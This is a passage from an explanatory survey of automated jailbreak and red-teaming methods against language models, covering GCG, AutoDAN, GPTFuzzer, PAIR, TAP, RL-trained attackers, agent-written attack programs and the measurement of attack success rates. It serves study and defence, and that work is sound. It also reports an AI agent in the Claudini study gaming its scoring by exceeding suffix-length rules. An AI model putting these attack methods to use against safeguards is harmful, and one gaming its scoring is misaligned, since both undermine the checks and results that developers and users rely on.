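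The hard part is choosing which swaps to try. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at every step, far too many to run through the model. The gradient, which the program computes from the model's weights, gives a quick estimate of how much each of these swaps would change the loss. The estimate is rough, because it treats the jump from one token to another as if it were a small, smooth change. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist. In the original settings, each step runs as follows:

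1. The program computes the gradient and lists the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 tokens.
2. It picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random and runs the model on each to find the actual loss.
3. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

After 500 steps, the program has scored 256,000 prompts. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but picked a single position in the suffix before looking for replacements. GCG considers every position, and because of this it made the open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful string much more often, succeeding 57% of the time compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

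Zou and colleagues searched for a universal jailbreak by summing the losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A single suffix then worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 98% with Vicuna-7B, another small open model.

### Transfer between models

GCG requires access to a model's weights, but it produces ordinary text that anyone can paste into a closed model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

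| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures describe models from 2023, and the last column makes the attack look more reliable than it was, since one success among several tries was enough. PaLM-2 also produced eight replies to each prompt, any of which could count as a success. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer improved during the first half of a search and then got worse while the loss kept falling, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the open models.

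Later work found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and none to several models whose developers had used human preferences in safety training. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. When the researchers optimised suffixes directly on the 13B version, the share of harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average. Some of the difference from the 2023 results may come from how answers were judged, because Meade and colleagues used a safety classifier where the earlier work had looked for refusal phrases. Chance also plays a part, since separate runs on the same model gave very different results.

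In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether indirect prompt injection attacks on AI agents transfer between models. They optimised GCG text on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the attacks that worked there on other models. These attacks succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who has only a small open model can therefore learn something about larger models in the same family, but little about a frontier model from another company.

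Researchers only partly understand what makes a suffix transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found in a statistical analysis that the best predictor of transfer was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusal. The relationship did not hold for every pair of models, and it was not significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

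### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Other methods don't use gradients and need only a score for each prompt. An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and builds each new generation from the best of the last. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a human-written role-play prompt and has a language model reword it into many variants. The highest-scoring variants pass unchanged into the next generation. The program also picks parents, favouring those with high scores, swaps sentences between them and has the language model reword some of the offspring. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace near-synonyms elsewhere.

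AutoDAN scores prompts with the same loss as GCG, based on how likely the target model is to give an agreeing reply, so the tester needs the model's token probabilities. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of requests, against 45% for GCG and 2% for the original handwritten prompt. Prompts it optimised on Llama-2 worked 66% of the time on GPT-3.5, against 17% for GCG's. Liu and colleagues suggest that readable prompts transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that models share, while gradients fit a suffix to the quirks of one model. Transfer still depended heavily on the target, and prompts optimised on Vicuna worked on Llama-2 only about 6% of the time. Some of AutoDAN's success also came from its handwritten starting prompt, which raised success on Llama-2 from 27% to 42% when added to a simpler version of the search.

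Fuzzing comes from software testing, where testers feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) describes the usual parts: valid starting inputs called seeds, rules for mutating them, feedback on which mutations look promising, and an "oracle" that decides whether the program has failed. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to chat models. Its seeds were jailbreak templates from the internet, each with a blank for the harmful request. In each round, the fuzzer selects a template, mutates it, fills in a request and sends the result to the target model. A judge model then assesses the reply, and if the template worked, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds.

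A fuzzer must divide its attempts between templates that have done well and those it has hardly tried. One of the selection rules that Yu and colleagues used gives each template the score

*r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where *r̄* is the template's average success, *n* is how often the program has selected it, *N* is the number of rounds so far, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. Take *c* = 1 after 100 rounds. A template with an average of 0.5 over 49 selections scores 0.93, while one with an average of 0.2 over only 4 selections scores 1.56, so the program tries the second. Even with this rule a search can get stuck on the descendants of one early success, and the researchers designed another version that explores more widely.

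GPTFuzz succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when it started from templates that had failed. Its templates also worked on models they had not been developed against, including Claude 2, where they succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 2% for GCG's suffixes. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the exact gap means little, but Claude 2 clearly wasn't resistant to attacks in general just because it resisted GCG.

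| | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, for the gradient | Token probabilities | Replies only |
| Source of the score | Probability of an agreeing opening | Probability of an agreeing opening | A judge's verdict on the reply |
| Cost | About 15 minutes per request on one data-centre GPU | About 12 minutes on the same GPU | One query to the target per attempt, plus the judge |
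| Readability | Mostly gibberish | Readable | Readable |

The times come from Liu and colleagues' tests on small models, and larger targets would take longer.

### Where the search fails

Gibberish is easy to detect by its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the average perplexity was about 1,028 for GCG's prompts against Llama-2, 54 for AutoDAN's and 23 for the handwritten one. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested filters that reject prompts with high perplexity. When the GCG search also had to keep perplexity low, it had trouble meeting both goals and its success rate fell. The filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

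*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes the "limited practical impact" of such attacks to how easily they are detected. Its method uses a second language model to steer the search towards coherent text, and filters caught the resulting attacks less often than those from other methods. A perplexity filter is therefore useful against basic GCG but gives little assurance against a search designed to produce normal prose.

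Testers also can't get gradients from closed models, though this may matter less than it first seemed. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random token swaps and changed nothing else. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The comparison covered only one small model and two groups of tasks, so it doesn't show that gradients never help. But it fits their broader result on the same model, where a black-box method that uses a language model to write the attacks beat GCG by 45% to 24% and took less than half the time per run.

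The deepest problem is the target, because a model can begin by agreeing and then give a vague, incomplete or harmless answer. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) calls this mismatch the "objective gap". *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) kept the GCG search but chose target openings that suited the particular model and tended to lead to full answers. The success rate on Llama-3 rose from 14% to 80%, as scored by a judge that looked beyond the opening. Much of GCG's apparent failure on that model therefore came from a badly chosen target, and a developer who had tested only with the standard opening would have thought the model far safer than it was.

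Other attacks do not target a fixed opening for the reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) bases the objective on how harmful the model's generated replies are. Its attack outperformed AdvPrefix on Llama 3 8B, with and without an added defence.

A suffix with a low loss can even work less well on new requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 GCG suffixes on requests other than the ones they were made for. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more, which would count as failures in the search, worked 71% of the time, more often than those with lower losses. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Zou and colleagues' observation that a long search can fit a suffix too closely to its original task.

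### Use in 2025 and 2026

Testers now use search mainly to stress-test defences, and they increasingly search over whole words and sentences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They describe gradient methods as "still unreliable" and generally recommend working directly with text, although their gradient attack reached 96% against one defence. Their own search used an evolutionary algorithm, with a language model suggesting the mutations.

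On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human contest collectively succeeded every time. The contest had more than 500 participants, so a typical tester would not necessarily beat the program. Still, Nasr and colleagues treat resistance to automated attacks as necessary but insufficient evidence of robustness.

Developers can run such attacks far more often than they can hold contests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The company owns the weights, but it assumes that an attacker can see at most the output probabilities, which an outsider can sometimes approximate. Black-box search has also become a realistic threat to commercial products. *Boundary Point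 Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated method that found universal jailbreaks against safeguards that leading companies had deployed.

White-box search remains useful for open-weight models and for defences whose designers can supply the weights. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 existing GCG-type algorithms and had them try to write better ones over repeated rounds of testing. Against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, success rose from 82% to 100%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, which suggests that earlier tests had used the existing algorithms well below their potential. The researchers propose this kind of automated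 search as the minimum test for any new defence.

However, the agents' scores needed checking. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on unseen targets.

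## Automated attacks written by language models

A language model can write a whole attack, read the target's reply and revise the attack, much as a human tester does. This requires only black-box access to the target, and the attacks read like normal text.

### Attacker, target and judge

Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
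3. A judge, usually another model, scores the answer.
4. The attacker uses the score to write its next prompt.

Testers can pass the score to the attacker as text, together with the earlier prompts and replies. They can also use the score to train the attacker, which changes its weights and makes it better at attacking in general.

The basic set-up comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the attacks. They prompted Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%).

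The researchers then used these successes to improve the attacker in three ways. Putting successful questions into its instructions as examples drew more offensive replies and kept its questions about as varied. Training it to imitate the successful questions worked about as well but reduced the variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, raised the success rate above 40%. However, the questions had converged on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

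The team also gave the attacker new instructions to look for other harms. The chatbot repeated private text from its training data, gave out real phone numbers as its own, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely. Perez and his co-authors recommended using the method alongside manual testing, since both the attacker and the judge have biases that can hide failures.

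### Refining a single attack

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which gives the attacker model the target's replies as feedback. Perez's attacker wrote its prompts without this feedback. PAIR's instructions to the attacker specify the harmful content to obtain and give general advice on persuasion, such as appealing to logic or authority. After a failed attempt, the attacker receives its full history of prompts, replies and scores, and writes out what to improve before trying again. The target receives only the newest prompt.

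PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three attempts, so it sends at most 90 prompts per harmful request. In testing, many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and never against Claude 2. A successful attack on Vicuna took ten queries on average. The gradient method GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded 56% of the time.

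Attacks in ordinary language also transferred better. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Neither method's prompts transferred to Claude 2.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), described by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), explores several versions of an attack at once. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each current prompt, an evaluator model discards those that seem unlikely to work, and the target answers the rest. If none succeeds, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring prompts for another round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which adds personas to TAP, describes this as a beam search, which carries forward only a fixed number of candidates. If the program keeps ten prompts and writes four variations of each, every round produces 40 candidates. Without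 pruning, the second round would produce 160 and the third 640.

On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. The researchers also tested TAP with one part removed at a time. Without branching, when the attacker wrote only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Pruning mainly reduced the number of queries, which nearly doubled without it, while success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method. PAIR's success rate was 60% in this test but 48% in its own paper, which used different requests and judges.

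### Searching for variety

PAIR and TAP stop once they find one working prompt for a goal written by a person. A developer who wants to know the range of a model's weaknesses needs many different prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) collects them in a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

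In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new risk and then for the new style. If the new prompt differs enough from the original, the target answers it. A judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe reply. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

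After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or only rewrote prompts within their own cells, so an attack on one kind of target was a useful starting point for an attack on another. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lists several successors to the method, including one that stores earlier versions of each prompt.

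People still choose the grid's rows and columns. The grid can guarantee a fraud prompt in every listed style, but it leaves out any risk or style that nobody thought to include.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker itself. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, set out to cure the repetition that Perez's team had seen. They train the attacker to make the average of the following sum as large as possible:

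*R*(*y*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*₀) − *λ*₀ log *π*(*x*) + *λ*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*B*₂(*x*)

Here *x* is the attacker's prompt, *y* is the target's reply, and *β* and the *λ*s are weights that the researchers choose.

- **Judged harm.** *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for the reply. In these experiments, it was the probability that the reply was toxic according to a classifier.
- **Penalty for unnatural text.** KL(*π*, *π*₀) measures how far the attacker's probabilities *π* have moved from those of the original model *π*₀. The original model writes ordinary language, so the penalty discourages gibberish.
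- **Bonus for randomness.** −log *π*(*x*) is large when the attacker gave the prompt a low probability. It is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for 50%, so an attacker that spreads its probability over many prompts earns more.
- **Bonuses for novelty.** *B*₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and *B*₂ falls as its meaning comes closer to theirs.

The reward for Perez's attacker had only the first two terms, which is why the attacker repeated itself. Suppose an attacker can use two tricks, and the judge gives trick A an average score of 0.9 and trick B 0.7. Alternating between them averages 0.8, while always using A averages 0.9, so training pushes the attacker towards A alone. Even if the tricks were equally good, a few lucky early successes with A would make the attacker use it more often, each further success would reinforce it, and nothing in the reward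 would push the attacker back towards B.

The scoring can also subtract half of each prompt's similarity to earlier prompts. After many repetitions, a prompt using A might have a similarity of 0.9, which would lower its score from 0.9 to 0.45. A prompt using B, with a similarity of 0.2, would drop from 0.7 to 0.6. The attacker then does better with B, until B prompts also become too similar to earlier ones.

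In tests on small models, the novelty bonuses produced more varied prompts without reducing success, and on models trained to follow instructions they increased success. Simpler remedies were less effective. A heavier penalty for unnatural text gave more variety but fewer successes, because it kept the attacker close to a model that was not good at attacking. More random sampling helped, but less than the novelty bonuses. The randomness bonus had little effect by itself, because a model can choose randomly among the same few tricks.

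The attacker, a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat that the classifier rated toxic. However, the replies quoted in the paper are absurd, and some could offend, but several contain nothing that most people would call toxic. For example, the classifier gave a 51% probability of toxicity to a reply that college football is not a real activity. Such replies can turn up because an attacker trained on a classifier's scores learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the target model's.

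### OpenAI's 2024 method

Hong's bonuses compare whole prompts, so an attacker can earn them by changing the subject while keeping the same tactic. To avoid this, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated an attack's goal from its tactic in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model produce thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. If the goal is an explanation of how to embezzle money, the judge checks whether the reply gives one in detail. The attacker also earns more for staying close to a sample prompt for its goal, which discourages it from writing the same attack for every goal.

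The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal. Its input includes its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and its reward is higher when a new attempt differs from all of them. The researchers measure differences in style alone by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removing the part that reflects the goal.

The attacker's total reward is the product of its individual rewards, not their sum. If one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty, and another scores 0.5 for each, both sums are 1.0 but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. A high success rate therefore can't make up for constant repetition. A further factor lowers the reward for long prompts, because the attacker had learned to raise its novelty score by padding its prompts with irrelevant text.

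The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. A variety score of 0 would mean that the attacks were identical by that measure.

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the instructions | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
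| Specific goals, no reward for novelty between attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals, rewarded for new attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Specific goals, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new method's attacks were much more varied but succeeded somewhat less often. Success here meant only that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the target's reply. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter while ignoring the goals they were given. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the goal specified, the rate was 15% for the attacker without novelty rewards and 3% for the two with them.

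The method worked better for indirect prompt injection, where success was measured only by the specific question. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, with little loss of overall variety. Results still differed widely between training runs and depended on details of the reward. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure variety, and that the curiosity-trained attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to them despite its variety score.

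### A general-purpose attacker

Most trained attackers learn from a filter for offensive or dangerous content, which may not detect newer problems such as a coding assistant leaking data. In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that could take any goal in plain words (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*). They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests models for known weaknesses.

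For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, trained on 36,220 sets of instructions built from this material. The reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, with a penalty of 0.2 for output in the wrong format. The attacker trained against three open-weight models, and the researchers measured its success against two of them, Qwen3-8B itself and Gemma 3 12B.

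The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training, up from 33.9% before training. Its success rate on goals it had never seen rose from 20.9% to 29.4%. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to new goals, but the gain was much smaller. Part of the drop in success rate between familiar and new goals may come from the judging, because a language model judged the familiar goals and garak's fixed pattern-matching programs judged the new ones. The success rate was zero for some new goals because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the programs checked for.

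The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than the trained model's. A reward for diversity helped in some runs but made others collapse. The researchers worked mainly in English and didn't have people check the results. But they showed that a safety-trained model can become an effective attacker, whereas OpenAI had started from a model without such training so that it wouldn't refuse the work.

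In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker, the target and the judge in turn, so that each adapted to changes in the others. They penalised attacks that resembled earlier successful ones. Over 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against the original Qwen3-8B, and from 13% to 32% against a Qwen3-8B version of DeepSeek-R1. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, because both targets are small and the attacker started from nine known ways of disguising a request.

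### Choosing among known tactics

A trained attacker may never try a tactic that people have already documented. *WildTeaming*, an earlier method, avoids this by drawing on public collections of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. It picks a request and some tactics at random and tells an attacker model to combine them. With two tactics per attack, there are more than 8 trillion combinations, most of which fail.

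*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice of combinations with a learned one, using a very small neural network with about 2,200 weights in its simplest form. Before each attack, the program draws 500 random combinations, and the network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty, and chooses the combination with the highest score. After the attack, it updates the network with the judge's verdict and bars the combination from being used again if it succeeded.

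Because the scores are drawn at random, a combination with a lower but more uncertain prediction can still get the higher score. If the network predicts 0.5 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second will score higher about a quarter of the time. The researchers tested an exploratory setting with wide curves and a focused one with narrower curves, making 10,000 attacks on each target. The table shows the success rates.

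| Target | Random choice | Exploratory | Focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The exploratory setting found more successful attacks than random choice, with about the same variety. The focused setting found far more, but its attacks were more alike. The network's training also carried over between models. After training on Mistral, the focused setting succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further training, nearly three times the rate for random choice.

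Zymet and colleagues also tested the method on the 400 requests of HarmBench, a public benchmark, with up to 150 tries at each. It succeeded on every request against Mistral and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. On Llama 3, TAP scored 24.4% and the best rival method scored 67.2%, but the figures for rival methods came from another paper. Allowing so many tries also inflates an attack's success rate. If each try had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would work about 99% of the time.

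All three main targets were open-weight models. Each experiment took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time. The method searches only among tactics people have already collected, although the attacker can word them in new ways.

### Agents that rewrite the attack program

In all the methods so far, people write the program that runs the loop, but in AutoRISE (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) an AI agent rewrites much of it. The coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, could change anything in a file of code that generates attacks, including the tactics, how to combine them, and which to use on which target. A separate language model wrote the attacks themselves.

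In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last test, proposes a reason for them and edits the file. The new program runs for five minutes, and three judge models vote on each reply. If the program's score has improved, the edit stays. Otherwise the agent undoes it. The agent also keeps notes for later cycles. The score is

*S* = 0.6 *r* + 0.1 *d* + 0.1 *n* + 0.1 *c* + 0.1 *t*

where *r* is the success rate, *d* is how much the attacks differ from each other, *n* is the share that differ from those of the last three cycles, *c* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* is the share of targets with at least one.

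To test whether editing code helped, the researchers ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles against only one target, GPT-4.1. Over the last 13 cycles, the agent that could change only numbers, such as how often to use each tactic, had an average success rate of 46%. The agent that could also add written descriptions of new tactics averaged 64%, and the one that could rewrite the whole program averaged 79%. The last two agents' best single cycles were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of rewriting the program was that the agent kept finding new attacks after the simpler methods had run out.

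The researchers then ran the full version twice and kept 200 successful prompts from each run. The Standard set came from attacks on four moderately resistant models, and the Frontier set from attacks on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The table compares both sets with JBDistill-Bench, the strongest existing set on average, by their success rates on five models that the agent had not attacked.

| Model | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier |
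|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The Standard set's lead of 17.0 percentage points depends heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model the agent had practised on. Without that model, the Standard set averages 28.0% against 19.5%, a lead of 8.5 points. The Frontier set does better on the remaining models, averaging 33.8%. In the Frontier run, the starting tactics succeeded only 1–2% of the time, which forced the agent to invent new ones. The new tactics seem to exploit weaknesses that several companies' models share.

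All the baselines, including the strongest, were fixed prompts that the researchers did not adapt to the target, so the result doesn't show that AutoRISE beats an attack that adapts, such as TAP. The same three judges guided the search and scored the final test, so an attack that exploited their shared mistakes would count as a success both times. The judges did agree with human labels about 90% of the time on 1,100 examples. A prompt that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time.

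AutoRISE shows that a capable model can carry on this research without supervision. The agent had instructions not to ask for permission and a warning that "the human may be away". The two runs took about 15 hours and cost $116. But people had supplied nine starting tactics, the categories of harm, the targets and the scoring system, so the agent worked out how to attack but did not decide what counted as a failure. Gautam and colleagues conclude that developers should plan for attackers who can change their whole method, not just the wording of their prompts.

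### What automation covers and what it misses

Automated methods can clearly produce more attacks than people can. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote attacks for seven months, and Perez's model wrote about 13 times as many questions. A PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. At that price, a developer can search for new attacks on each version of a model instead of replaying old prompts.

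Questions written by models also expose failures that people tend to overlook. Perez and colleagues compared model-written questions with those that paid human adversaries had written for another project. One of the trained models matched the human adversaries in both success and variety. But 36% of the human-written questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained model's and at most 19% of the trained models'. People trying to provoke a chatbot often start by being rude, whereas the models generated many polite questions that still drew offensive replies, a kind of failure that an ordinary user could run into by accident.

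Automated attackers are weaker than human testers at discovering new kinds of harm, because they need a goal and a judge that can recognise success. OpenAI's human testers found GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, which an attacker rewarded for eliciting toxic text would not have noticed. OpenAI therefore uses people to find new issues and models to produce many attacks on each. It reports that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or find new ones that don't work. Human testers can be repetitive too, but they can report a surprising reply that has nothing to do with the assigned goal, while an automated attacker will discard it unless the judge gives it a high score.

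## How the success of attacks is measured

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a judge decides that an attack worked. The two can differ greatly. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeed exactly once on 30 of the goals, the rate is 3% by attempts and 30% by goals. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count goals, even though the name suggests attacks, and that researchers often don't explain clearly how they calculated the rate.

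Two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity, such as the chance of success on a single attempt, and both tests measure that quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. Comparisons between jailbreaks often fail it too, because one method was given more attempts than the other.

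### The choice of goals

The success rate depends first on what testers ask for. Chouldechova and her co-authors examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Acceptable requests raise the success rate without revealing a weakness, because a model that answers them has not failed.

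### Judges and thresholds

Early studies often counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. This rule also counts gibberish, evasions and answers to a different question as successes. Research groups also used different requests and judges, so readers couldn't tell whether a higher success rate came from a better attack or an easier test.

Two public benchmarks from 2024 tried to improve how attack success is measured. HarmBench gave researchers a common set of requests and a common model for judging the replies. StrongREJECT rated replies on a scale, so that a vague answer scored lower than a detailed one. It also found that earlier judges had overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because a jailbreak that stops a model from refusing can also make its answers worse.

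When a judge scores replies on a scale, the success rate depends on the threshold for counting a reply as harmful. If five of ten replies score 0, two score 0.5, two score 0.75 and one scores 1, the success rate is 50% with a threshold of 0.5, 30% with 0.75 and 10% with 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a StrongREJECT judge that gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a looser criterion and counted any reply with information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, because an attacker might be able to use fragments.

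Even the top score doesn't establish that instructions would work. A judge model can recognise text that looks like a recipe, but it may miss a wrong quantity or a missing step. For dangerous chemistry or biology, specialists need to check whether the answer is correct and complete, and whether it contains anything the attacker couldn't find with a web search. CSET (2025) notes that how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends on the attacker's existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. A success rate therefore measures how often safeguards fail, but gives little indication of how much damage would follow.

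Experts can't grade thousands of replies, but they can grade a sample, which lets testers estimate how often the automated judge is wrong.

### How judge errors distort the rate

A judge can miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the test will report on average, when each goal gets one attempt:

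reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags about 29 of the other 980. It therefore reports about 47 successes, or 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%. More than 60% of the reported successes are false alarms. False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, because almost all the outputs are then harmless.

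Testers who know the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

*α* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless outputs but the testers believed it flagged 4%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.9%, less than half the correct figure.

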